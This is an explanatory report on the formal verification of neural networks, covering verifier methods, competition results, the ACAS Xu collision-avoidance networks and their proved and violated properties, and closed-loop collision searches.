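# Formal verification claims for deployed neural controllers and perception systems

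## What a proof about a neural network says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Computer scientists developed it for hand-written programs and later extended it to neural networks, including networks that advise pilots, recognise objects for cars, dose drugs and regulate power grids. Normally, a program called a verifier searches for a proof or a counterexample, which is an input in the set for which the property fails.

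*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces both neural networks and program verification to Alan Turing, who proposed a simple kind of trainable network in 1948 and proved a small factorial program correct in 1949. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) dates the first method for verifying networks to 2001. That method handled a single hidden layer, and for years dedicated tools could handle only 10 or 20 hidden nodes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) then proved properties of early prototype networks for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, each with 300 hidden nodes.

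Calling a network "formally verified" means little unless the reader knows which network was verified, which property was proved and under which assumptions. Anyone relying on the network will also want to know whether it ever worked in ordinary use and what evidence an authority accepted.

### Networks, properties and tests

A feed-forward neural network turns one list of numbers into another, layer by layer. Each node multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed numbers (weights), adds another fixed number (a bias) and passes the sum through an activation function. Most verifiers concentrate on the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The whole network is a linear formula as long as no ReLU switches between these two states, but the switching that makes the network useful also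 makes it hard to analyse.

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) expresses a property as an implication that if the input x belongs to a set X, then the output f(x) belongs to a set Y. For a robot, X might contain every sensor reading with an obstacle on the right, and Y every output except "turn right". Researchers most often study local robustness, which holds when small changes to a given input do not change the output by more than a fixed amount. For an image classifier, X contains every image in which each pixel is within ε of the corresponding pixel in a chosen photograph, and Y contains every output that still gives the original label the highest score.

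A test evaluates the network on a single input, so even a large set of tests covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Bunel and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues examined a Boeing classifier whose input is a picture of 255 by 255 pixels in three colours, or 195,075 numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power 195,075 pictures around a single photograph, and a proof of local robustness covers all of them. Tests have the advantage that engineers can run them on the real computer with the real camera, while a proof applies to a mathematical description of the network.

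### How a verifier finds a proof

A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show the main methods at work. Let x range over the interval [0, 1], and let

y = a + b, where a = ReLU(2x − 1) and b = ReLU(1 − 2x).

The property to verify is that y never exceeds 1.5. A person can see that it holds, because y equals |2x − 1|, which is at most 1 on this interval. A verifier needs a method that also works when the answer isn't obvious by inspection.

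Constraint solving starts by assuming that a counterexample exists. The verifier lists the conditions it would have to meet (x lies in [0, 1], a and b obey their formulas, and y is greater than 1.5) and looks for a contradiction. Linear constraints are easy for a computer, but a ReLU is not linear, so the verifier considers its active and inactive states separately. If a is active and b is inactive, then x is at least 0.5 and y = 2x − 1, which is at most 1. If b is active and a is inactive, y is again at most 1. If both are active or both are inactive, x must be 0.5 and y is 0. All four cases contradict y > 1.5, so no counterexample exists.

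Two families of solver automate this. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) couples a search through logical cases with a solver for arithmetic. A naive version may have to examine 2ⁿ cases for a network with n ReLUs. Reluplex, the SMT method of Katz and colleagues, avoids most of them: it lets some ReLU constraints fail temporarily, corrects them one at a time, and splits into cases only when the corrections keep failing. Mixed-integer programming encodes each ReLU's state as a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. In the example, 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, and four inequalities then pin down a:

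a ≥ 0, a ≥ 2x − 1, a ≤ δ, a ≤ (2x − 1) + (1 − δ).

Setting δ = 0 forces a to be 0, and δ = 1 forces a to equal 2x − 1. A general-purpose optimiser can then solve the problem.

Bound propagation works forwards instead. It passes the whole input set through the network at once and keeps, at each node, a simple shape that is certain to contain every value the node can take. The general theory behind it is called abstract interpretation. With intervals as the shape, 2x − 1 lies in [−1, 1], so a lies in [0, 1]. Similarly, b lies in [0, 1], so the sum lies in [0, 2]. This proves y ≤ 2 but not y ≤ 1.5, because the intervals don't record that a and b depend on the same x and cannot both be large. Albarghouthi gives an even simpler example, a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always 0, yet for x in [0, 1] interval bounds allow anything from −1 to 1.

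Better shapes preserve such relations. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) stays on or below the line (z + 1)/2. Substituting the two formulas gives a ≤ x and b ≤ 1 − x, so y ≤ 1, which proves the property without case analysis. In deep networks, though, the gap between each ReLU and its line feeds into the next layer, so linear bounds can also become too loose.

Branch and bound combines the two approaches. The verifier computes cheap bounds, and where they are too loose it splits the problem and bounds each part again. In the example one split of the input at x = 0.5 is enough, even with plain intervals:

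| Range of x | Range of a | Range of b | Range of y | Proves y ≤ 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 2] | No |
| [0, 0.5] | 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | Yes |
| [0.5, 1] | [0, 1] | 0 | [0, 1] | Yes |

Splitting the input works well for networks with few inputs but poorly for images, so Bunel and colleagues designed a way to split on ReLU states instead. They also showed that Reluplex is a special case of branch and bound, which is now the dominant method. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools combined branch and bound with linear bounds computed on graphics processors, as they had the year before.

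### Sound, complete and false alarms

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. Interval bounds on their own are sound because the interval always contains the true range. They are not complete. In the example, y ≤ 1.5 is true, but interval bounds cannot prove it because they only establish y ≤ 2. A tool that treated the bound of 2 as a violation would raise a false alarm, since y never exceeds 1 for x in [0, 1]. The property y ≤ 0.9 is false because x = 0 gives y = 1, a counterexample that can be confirmed by evaluating the network once. Splitting on ReLU states makes a method complete because there are finitely many combinations of states and the network is linear within each one, so a solver can find the exact answer.

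Papers use "sound" and "complete" in different ways. Bunel and colleagues call methods that can only find counterexamples "unsound". Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it confirms every true property. By that definition, a tool that answers "true" whenever it fails to find a counterexample would count as complete, even though that answer is unreliable.

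A verifier can still contain bugs when its method has been proved sound and complete, as Katz and colleagues proved theirs to be. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once and one unfinished newcomer did so 955 times, partly because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. A wrong "proved" is the dangerous kind of error and the hardest to catch, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer and can expose the error only if another tool finds a counterexample. They therefore include some problems with a known answer or a counterexample they have hidden. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want every tool to output its proof, which would let an independent program check it.

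### How hard the problem is

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a linear property is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one, or rules one out, for every network. Such a method would show that P = NP, which is an open question in computer science. Katz and colleagues argued for the result by turning 3-SAT problems, a standard type of logic puzzle, into networks, so that solving the network problem would solve the puzzle.

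Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired gaps in the original proof. One gap was that the proof set no limit on the length of the numbers in a counterexample, and a counterexample can be checked quickly only if its numbers are not too long. They also showed that the problem is just as hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values, one of them zero, so a simple design does not guarantee an easy proof. If the number of ReLUs is capped, though, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, however large the rest of the network is.

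NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and actual networks can be far easier or nearly as bad. Kouvaros and colleagues met both. One of their two Boeing networks predicts collisions during landing from eight numbers, with 256 hidden nodes, and their verifier answered every question about it in under a second. The other was the image classifier, with roughly 100,000 nodes. They picked 20 photographs and allowed two hours for each:

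| Perturbation radius ε | Proved robust | Counterexample found | No answer in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Even the proofs at the smallest radius took about 42 minutes each on average. At the middle radius, more than half of the photographs timed out, which is not evidence that the property holds or that it fails.

Tools have improved much since then. In the main track of the 2026 competition, the winner settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, on networks with about a hundred to 138 million parameters. Proofs remain harder to find than counterexamples. A deliberately minimal entry, which only searched for counterexamples and then tried linear bounds without splitting, found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while the winner found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. Developers can also train a network to make proofs easier,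 but this lowers its accuracy. One such classifier in the competition correctly labels 84% of the small test images in the CIFAR-10 data set when trained for robustness to changes of 2/255 per pixel. When the same design is trained for 8/255, accuracy falls to 57%, and 35% of images have a proof of robustness.

### What else has to be true

A proof shows that a mathematical model of a network has a mathematical property. Whether the proof protects anyone depends on several things outside it, starting with the choice of property. Nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat or a pedestrian, so engineers verify only parts of what they want. For example, a robot proven never to turn right towards an obstacle may still drive straight into one. Albarghouthi and other researchers argue that writing the specification is harder than verifying it.

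The input set X also has to cover the inputs the system will encounter. Engineers call the conditions in which a system is meant to work its operational design domain (ODD). When a network takes only a few physical quantities as input, X can sometimes span their full range. Local robustness is much narrower, because a proof for 20 photographs does not extend to other photographs.

The deployed network must also use the same arithmetic as the proof. Most proofs assume exact real numbers, and Szász and colleagues showed that a verifier can correctly bound the exact output and still fail to bound the output the machine computes with rounded numbers.

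An open-loop property concerns a single evaluation of the network, while a closed-loop property concerns the network acting repeatedly on a physical system, where each output changes the next input. Proving a closed-loop property requires equations for how the aircraft, the patient or the plant responds, and how well the proof applies to the real system depends on how accurate those equations are. Closed-loop proofs also tend to cover a limited number of steps because, as Kouvaros and colleagues note, verification over an unlimited number of steps is often undecidable, meaning that no program can answer the question in every case. Their own results are open-loop, and their landing network was trained using a two-dimensional simulator in which vehicles on the ground move like cars without mass.

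Finally, a proof applies only when sensor errors stay within the range it assumes. A proof with a radius of 1 doesn't cover a sensor that is off by 2. The landing network takes the position, heading and speed of both vehicles as given. Kouvaros and colleagues allowed an error in one of these numbers at a time across 50 collision cases. An error in the other vehicle's speed could change the prediction in three cases, and an error in any other number could change it in one.

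When a proof fails or cannot be obtained, engineers commonly repair the network or add a run-time monitor. Repair changes the trained network's weights or structure to remove a known violation, sometimes with a proof that the violation is gone. A run-time monitor is a simpler component that checks the network during operation and can override it or switch to a backup.

### From study to service

The word "deployed" causes confusion. Szász and colleagues use it for a network running on a particular computer, whether or not anyone depends on the result. It is more useful to distinguish networks that have been studied, tried on hardware or put in service. A network has been studied if researchers analysed it on a computer with recorded data or a simulator, and tried on hardware if it flew, drove or controlled a machine in a trial. It is in service only if people use it in ordinary operation.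 On the evidence here, which came from a set of photographs and a simulator, both Boeing networks count as studied.

Aviation systems need approval before they enter service, and the authority demands more evidence when a failure could do more harm. The design assurance level (DAL) reflects this on a scale based on the effect of a failure: A (catastrophic), B (hazardous), C (major), D (minor) and E (no effect on safety). An IDAL is the level for one item, meaning a piece of hardware or software that engineers analyse as a unit. A means of compliance is the evidence that an authority agrees to accept as showing that a rule is met. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term learning assurance for the planned activities that show a trained model meets its requirements.

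A proof about a neural network is one part of the evidence for certifying the system that uses it. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), written for NASA, lists the evidence a US approval might draw on: sound requirements, representative training data, the measured performance of the trained model, its faithful conversion into executable form, and its integration into the aircraft. The report includes formal methods among the ways to check each stage. The NASA team left for a later revision the question of how much evidence would be enough at a given level of criticality.

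## Collision avoidance: the ACAS Xu networks and what was proved of them

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and issues instructions, called advisories, for avoiding them. Large commercial aircraft worldwide must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which was developed in response to mid-air collisions between airliners. A newer family of systems, ACAS X, is designed to reduce both collisions and unnecessary alerts. It includes ACAS Xa for crewed aircraft and ACAS Xu for unmanned aircraft. The best-known verified neural networks are compressed copies of the ACAS Xu logic for horizontal turns.

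Once a second, this logic chooses one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak left or weak right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or strong right turn at 3 degrees per second. The choice depends on seven inputs. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, give the ranges over which the system should work:

| Input | Range |
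|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft (the intruder) | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to own heading | −π to π radians |
| Heading of the intruder, relative to own heading | −π to π radians |
| Own speed | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | nine values from 0 to 100 seconds |
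| Previous advisory | the five advisories |

### A table computed before the flight

The advisories come from a table of scores. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trace the scores to a Markov decision process. This is a mathematical model of an encounter that lists the possible states, the available actions, the probability of each next state, and a reward or penalty for each step. Collisions carry penalties, and so do disruptive alerts. A method called dynamic programming then computes a score Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s, using an equation of the form

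Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′).

Here R is the immediate reward, P is the probability of moving to state s′, the sum runs over all next states, and the maximum runs over the actions available there. An action's value is therefore its immediate reward plus the average, weighted by probability, of the best value available from each next state. A computer calculates these values on the ground, working backwards from states whose outcome is known. In flight, the system finds the table entries nearest to its estimate of the situation and picks the advisory with the highest score.

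The difficulty is that the full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers shrank it by a factor of 180 by dropping states in regions where the scores change smoothly, which left 120 million states with five scores each. These 600 million numbers still need over 2 gigabytes, and Julian and colleagues estimated that older certified avionics could hold less than 120 megabytes. Newer hardware has enough memory, but certifying it is slow and expensive.

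### From one table to 45 networks

Julian and four co-authors proposed compressing the table with a neural network in 2016. The 2018 paper compares this with simpler methods. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes gave a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of its states. A single network with about 600,000 parameters took up 2.4 megabytes and differed from the table in 2.02% of states, or roughly 2.4 million.

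A network with accurate scores can still choose the wrong advisory, because in many states the two best advisories have almost equal scores and a tiny error swaps them. Julian and colleagues therefore increased the training penalty for scoring the best advisory too low or any other advisory too high, so that the remaining errors tended to preserve the ranking. The network reproduced the table's turn advisories 90–94% of the time with this asymmetric penalty, compared with 72–74% with ordinary squared error.

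The single network took 50 times as long as a table lookup, which mattered because the system may face 30 intruders at once and must evaluate hundreds of states within a second. The team instead trained a separate small network for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values for the time until loss of vertical separation, giving 45 networks with five inputs each. Only one network runs for any given state, and evaluation became slightly faster than a table lookup.

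The first set of 45 was less safe than the table in simulation. Two changes to the training data closed the gap. The team removed an abrupt jump in the clear-of-conflict score, to be added back after the network has run, and took account of the cost adjustments that the operating system applies to the scores. They then compared the results over 10 million simulated encounters:

| Measure | Table | First 45 networks | Final 45 networks |
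|---|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collisions per million encounters | 147 | 185 | 145 |
| Chance of an alert | 67.1% | 56.7% | 65.1% |
| Chance of reversing the turn direction | 2.7% | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| Chance of interrupting an alert too early | 9.7% | 7.0% | 8.0% |

The final networks' collision rate was roughly the same as the table's, differing by two per million, and they reversed direction a little more often. Julian and colleagues pointed to Reluplex as a way to cover the states that simulations miss.

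### Ten properties

The networks that Katz and colleagues examined with Reluplex have six hidden layers of 50 nodes each, compared with the 45-node layers in the 2018 paper. Each network has about 13,000 parameters, and all 45 networks together take up less than 3 megabytes. The best advisory is the one with the lowest score, not the highest as in the table.

General-purpose solvers could not cope with networks of this size. In a preliminary comparison on eight simple problems with a four-hour limit, the best of them solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each. Katz and colleagues then wrote ten properties that describe sensible behaviour. Three of them show what such a property looks like in numbers:

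- **Property 1.** If the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away (about 17 kilometres), the own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, and the intruder flies at 60 feet per second or less, then the score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500.
- **Property 3.** If the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, with a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians (almost directly opposite), and the two speeds are at least 980 and 960 feet per second, then clear of conflict does not have the lowest score.
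- **Property 8.** If the aircraft are 100 seconds from losing vertical separation, the previous advisory was weak left, and an intruder behind and to the right flies a nearly parallel course with both speeds between 600 and 1,200 feet per second, then the best advisory is either clear of conflict or weak left.

The table below compares the Reluplex results with those of the 2026 verification competition, which Ladner and colleagues report. The last column assumes that the competition's numbered problems follow the original order of properties and networks. The competition doesn't name the properties, but the verdicts fit that order.

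| Property | Networks | Reluplex, 2017 | Reluplex time | Competition, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: clear-of-conflict score at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours | 45 proved |
| 2. Same situation: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours | 2 proved, 34 violated |
| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: clear of conflict is not best | 42 | 42 proved | 8 hours | 42 proved |
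| 4. Intruder close ahead, moving away more slowly: clear of conflict is not best | 42 | 42 proved | 3 hours | 42 proved |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5 hours | Proved |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 50 hours | Proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – | Violated |
| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Violated | 11 hours | Violated |
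| 9. Nearby intruder after weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 hours | Proved |
| 10. Far-away intruder after strong left: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 6 hours | Proved |

Katz and colleagues decided that property 2 was too strict and its violations acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory and may therefore keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8, the other violated property, exposed a real defect, an input for which the network's output did not match the table's. It confirmed a discrepancy that simulations had already suggested and led the team to plan retraining.

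They also tested local robustness around five arbitrary inputs to one network. For three inputs, the network's advisory stayed the same under every change up to 0.1, the largest radius tested. For the other two, the proof succeeded at 0.025 and failed at 0.05. An acceptable radius would therefore have to be set separately for different parts of the input range.

### From days to seconds

The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each problem. It checked properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. Three of the thirteen tools solved them all, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. One of the three, PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, proved property 1 in under three seconds per network and little more than a minute for all 45. Reluplex had taken 110 hours on 41 of them. Property 6 took PyRAT about 10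 seconds, compared with 50 hours for Reluplex. Faster hardware, including graphics processors, accounts for part of the gain.

These problems no longer distinguish the leading tools. A team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, another of the three verifiers with a perfect result, in two months with an AI coding assistant. Even the deliberately minimal entry settled 92 of the 186 problems. The competition has since added 100 more ACAS Xu problems in a format that can express relations between several networks or several runs of one network. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, solved all of those too.

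Reluplex could neither prove nor disprove property 7, the only one of the ten that covers the full range of all five inputs. A faster tool, the competition winner, later found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds. So in at least one situation, the network advises a strong turn even though the aircraft are 100 seconds from losing vertical separation.

Reluplex reported a violation of property 2 on one network where several later tools report a proof. Rounding error may explain the disagreement. Katz and colleagues had proved their method sound for exact arithmetic, but Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed. They monitored the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, though they acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

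### What a proved property guarantees

A proof of property 3 covers even the states between the points of the original table, but only within a tiny input set. Property 1 covers about one part in 5,000 of the full range of the five inputs, and property 3 covers about one part in 40 million. Volume is a poor measure of importance, since a head-on approach matters far more than its share of the range suggests, but the proofs still leave out almost all of the situations the networks were trained for.

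A property's numerical conditions can also cover fewer cases than its verbal description. Property 3 concerns an intruder "directly ahead" and "moving towards the ownship" (the aircraft using ACAS Xu). Relative headings run from −π to π, and both ends of that range describe the same direction. An intruder with a heading of −3.11 radians is therefore approaching as directly as one at 3.11, but the property requires a heading of at least 3.10, which excludes the first. A reader who knows only the verbal description would assume that the proof covers both.

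A larger limitation is that, for two aircraft at the same altitude, property 3 concerns a moment when no turn can help. At the speeds it specifies, the aircraft approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover the last 1,800 feet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the aircraft sideways by less than 30 feet. Bak and Tran count a horizontal distance under 500 feet as a near mid-air collision when there is no vertical separation. A network could therefore satisfy the property and still have issued its warning far too late. The property also rules out only one of the five advisories, so a network could advise a turn in the wrong direction and still satisfy it.

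The network's best score does not always become the advisory. Because sensors are imperfect, the system that Julian and colleagues describe considers several possible states, weights each state's scores by its probability and adds them up. Suppose two states are equally likely and the lowest score is best. In one state, clear of conflict scores 2, left scores 1 and right scores 9. In the other, clear of conflict again scores 2, but left scores 9 and right scores 1. Clear of conflict is not the best choice in either state, as property 3 requires. But its average score is 2, while both turns average 5, so the system would advise no turn. A property that names a single best advisory, such as property 5, still holds after averaging if all the possible states lie in its input set. Even then, the adjustments that the system makes to the scores after the network has run could change the result.

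Since the networks are meant to replace the table, agreement with it would be a more natural requirement, but none of the ten properties includes it. All ten are also open-loop properties, so they do not establish that the aircraft avoid each other. Bak and Tran found encounters in which these networks lead to a collision even when the sensors are perfect and the aircraft follows every advisory immediately.

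### Whether these networks ever flew in service

The research literature suggests that no formally verified neural network flies in ACAS X, contrary to a common claim. Katz and colleagues wrote in 2017 that ACAS Xu development had so far focused on the lookup table and that the networks were a potential replacement. They called the networks "real-world" and "an early prototype" in the same sentence, which may have encouraged the misunderstanding. ACAS Xu flew in trials on NASA's Ikhana aircraft in 2014, two years before the first paper on the networks. In 2018 Julian and colleagues still described the use of neural networks in safety-critical certified avionics as "unprecedented".

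Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) give the same account in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. They write that ACAS X relies on a table of precalculated data, that neural networks are one way to reduce its size, and that aviation has no certification process for AI-based systems. They also object that a network does not reproduce the table exactly, which has led some researchers to propose a hybrid of the two. Their paper is a preprint from the German Aerospace Center and mentions ACAS X only as background, so it is weaker evidence than the approval documents for a particular version would be. Still, none of these papers reports a neural version in service or an authority that accepted the Reluplex proofs as evidence for approval, so this report counts the 45 networks as studied rather than deployed.

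Dynamic programming calculates the table's scores from a model of encounters that engineers have specified. The table is sometimes called "machine learning", which is partly right, because a computer works out the best advisory for each state, and reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, addresses the same kind of decision problem with closely related equations. But machine learning normally means fitting a model to data or experience. The finished table is a list of numbers that does not change in flight, and checking it requires no neural network verifier. A computer could check property 3 by looking up every table entry that applies in that region, because there are finitely many of them.

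## From a single advisory to a whole encounter

An encounter can last a minute or more, so the system issues dozens of advisories, one after another. If s is the state of the encounter (the positions, headings and speeds of both aircraft) and a is the advisory, one pass through the closed loop is

aₜ = N(sₜ, aₜ₋₁), then sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ).

N stands for the 45 networks, together with the rules that select a network and then an advisory. F stands for the motion of the two aircraft over one second. The closed-loop property is that no permitted starting state ever leads to a near mid-air collision ("collision" in the rest of this section).

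Proofs about N alone cannot establish this. Suppose the system advises a strong left turn, then a strong right, then a strong left again. Each advisory satisfies property 3 because none is "clear of conflict", yet the aircraft flies almost straight ahead. An open-loop proof also stops applying once the aircraft leaves the input set that the proof covers. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) therefore describes the open-loop properties as "sanity checks".

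### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran set out to prove the closed-loop property for the early prototype networks over their full operating range. They made their assumptions as favorable to the system as they reasonably could. The sensors are perfect, the own aircraft obeys every advisory immediately and exactly, its turns are ideal, the intruder flies straight, and both aircraft keep a constant speed. An encounter begins just outside the system's range, with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart.

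Their method starts with state quantisation, which means rounding the state to a grid before it reaches the network. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, and a computer can simply run it on each of them. The first grid had steps of 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. Bak and Tran divided all possible collisions along the same lines. They needed 4 squares to cover the collision circle, which has a radius of 500 feet, 11 ranges for the own speed, 12 for the intruder's speed, 240 for the heading, 5 for the last advisory, and 2 for whether the aircraft were at the same altitude throughout or converging vertically:

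4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 sets of collision states.

The program works backwards from each set. Suppose the last advisory was weak right. At a fixed turn rate, the motion obeys the linear equation z′ = Az, where z lists the positions and velocities of both aircraft. The state one second earlier was therefore e^(−A)z, which a computer can calculate for a whole set at once. The program then evaluates the five networks that could have been running at that moment on every grid point in the earlier set. It keeps the points where at least one network outputs weak right and discards the others, because a different advisory would have led the aircraft somewhere else. It repeats this from the remaining points until either none are left or one of them puts the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where an encounter can begin.

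If no chain reaches a starting state, the quantised system is safe. If one does, the collision might still be an artefact of the rounding, so Bak and Tran take a starting point from the chain and simulate the encounter with the original networks and no rounding. When the aircraft miss each other, they halve one of the grid steps and search again. They showed that this process eventually either proves the quantised system safe or finds a real collision in the original one.

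### The collisions

The search found a collision in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors, and the original networks collided too. Bak and Tran publish four such encounters:

| Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | Starting distance (ft) | Altitude | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | 62,001 | Same | Turned right as soon as the intruder was in range, but too slowly |
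| 114 | 1,100 | 61,462 | Same | Turned into the intruder's path |
| 964 | 1,198 | 61,019 | Converging over 75 seconds | Kept turning right in the final seconds |
| 111 | 390 | 60,960 | Same | Switched from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |

In the second encounter, the own aircraft flies at about 78 miles per hour, and an intruder approaches from behind and to the left at about 750. If neither aircraft turned, the intruder would cross behind and pass on the right, about 4,260 feet away as calculated from the published starting state. After seven seconds the system advises a weak right turn. It keeps advising right turns until the own aircraft has turned through almost 90 degrees, and 61 seconds after the start the two are 254 feet apart, a collision that would not have happened without the system.

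Bak and Tran think a jump in the network's input probably caused the collision in the fourth encounter. The angle to the intruder, like the relative heading, has two values for a single direction. For this angle, −π and π both mean directly behind. When the intruder crosses the line directly behind the aircraft, the input jumps from one end of its range to the other, although the relative positions have barely changed. The advisory flips at the same moment.

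These encounters are rare. Bak and Tran also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations at equal altitude, drawing speeds and angles evenly from the operating range. An average of 17 simulations per batch ended in collision, or about one in 88,000. With converging altitudes, the average was 0.07 per batch. Most of the simulated collisions involved a slow own aircraft and a very fast intruder. The fastest own aircraft to collide in any same-altitude simulation flew at 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a case at 882. Real traffic does not have evenly distributed speeds, so these figures do not estimate risk in service. But a system can perform well on average, as the final networks did in the simulations by Julian and colleagues, and still steer particular aircraft into each other.

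### Which system the result covers

The result concerns only the early prototype networks, so it does not show that ACAS Xu itself, which relies on the lookup table, is unsafe. It also does not show that compressing the table into networks caused the collisions, because the table might give the same advisories.

The favourable assumptions strengthen the counterexamples, because nobody can attribute the collisions to a noisy sensor or a slow pilot. They weaken any proof made under the same assumptions. Bak and Tran did obtain one by restricting the own aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With a finer grid the program checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no collision. This proof has two further limits:

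- It covers the system with rounding, so it would apply to an aircraft only if engineers built the same rounding into the controller. The controller would then behave like a large lookup table, which is what the networks were meant to replace.
- It checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying at 1,200 feet per second can close by 2,400 feet in that time, while the collision circle is 1,000 feet across, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

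### Why errors grow when the search runs forwards

Most other closed-loop studies use forward reachability. They start at the beginning of the encounter and compute a set that contains every state the aircraft could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. As in bound propagation, the program replaces each exact set with a simpler, larger shape (an over-approximation), so a collision it finds may involve only states the aircraft cannot reach.

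That extra space accumulates. Seen from a turning aircraft, everything outside rotates, at 3 degrees per second in a strong turn. Suppose the intruder's position is uncertain within a square 100 feet wide, and the program can store only upright boxes. After one second the square has rotated by 3 degrees, and the smallest upright box around it is wider by a factor of cos 3° + sin 3°, or about 1.051. The program then rotates this larger box and encloses it again:

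| Seconds of strong turn | Smallest box around the true set (ft) | Box after enclosing every second (ft) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 137 | 164 |
| 20 | 137 | 270 |
| 30 | 100 | 444 |
| 60 | 100 | 1,974 |

After a minute the true set is again an upright square 100 feet wide, but the program's box is almost twice as wide as the collision circle.

The network adds to the problem because a larger box is more likely to contain states with different advisories, and the program must then follow each advisory separately. With two possible advisories at every step, there are 1,024 branches after ten steps, and with all five there are almost 10 million. The program can merge branches to save time, but the merged box contains more extra space. Splitting the boxes reduces the error but multiplies the computation.

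### How far the forward proofs got

Julian and Kochenderfer studied VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, two simplified systems they modelled on early versions of ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu. The networks have five hidden layers of 25 nodes each. They divided the state space into cells and used the verifier ReluVal to find every advisory that could occur somewhere in each cell. They then assumed that any of those advisories could occur anywhere in the cell, and marked all the cells the aircraft could reach a second later. They repeated this until the set of reachable cells stopped changing. If that set contains no collision, the proof rules out collisions for an unlimited time, which few closed-loop proofs do.

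For VerticalCAS, the proof succeeded with 653,600 cells and an intruder in level flight. It still held when the own aircraft's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, although the guaranteed vertical separation when the aircraft first met horizontally fell from 390 feet to 101, against a limit of 100. It failed at 6 feet per second squared. A pilot delay of three seconds also made collisions reachable, because the network kept reversing its advisory while the pilot was still following an older one. The proof succeeded again when a rule prohibited a second reversal.

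HorizontalCAS was harder. It needed 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time, even with the own aircraft fixed at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. The proof guaranteed a separation of 1,046 feet if both aircraft flew exactly as expected, but a slight relaxation of the turn rates broke it. Networks retrained to alert more often tolerated an error of 0.2 degrees per second. The proof also failed in two other cases:

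- When both aircraft flew at the same speed, the extra space in the cells let the modelled intruder come closer than a real one could, until it reached a collision.
- When position measurements could be wrong by 5%, ReluVal took about a hundred times longer, and many cells allowed both strong left and strong right. The model could then alternate between them until the aircraft collided.
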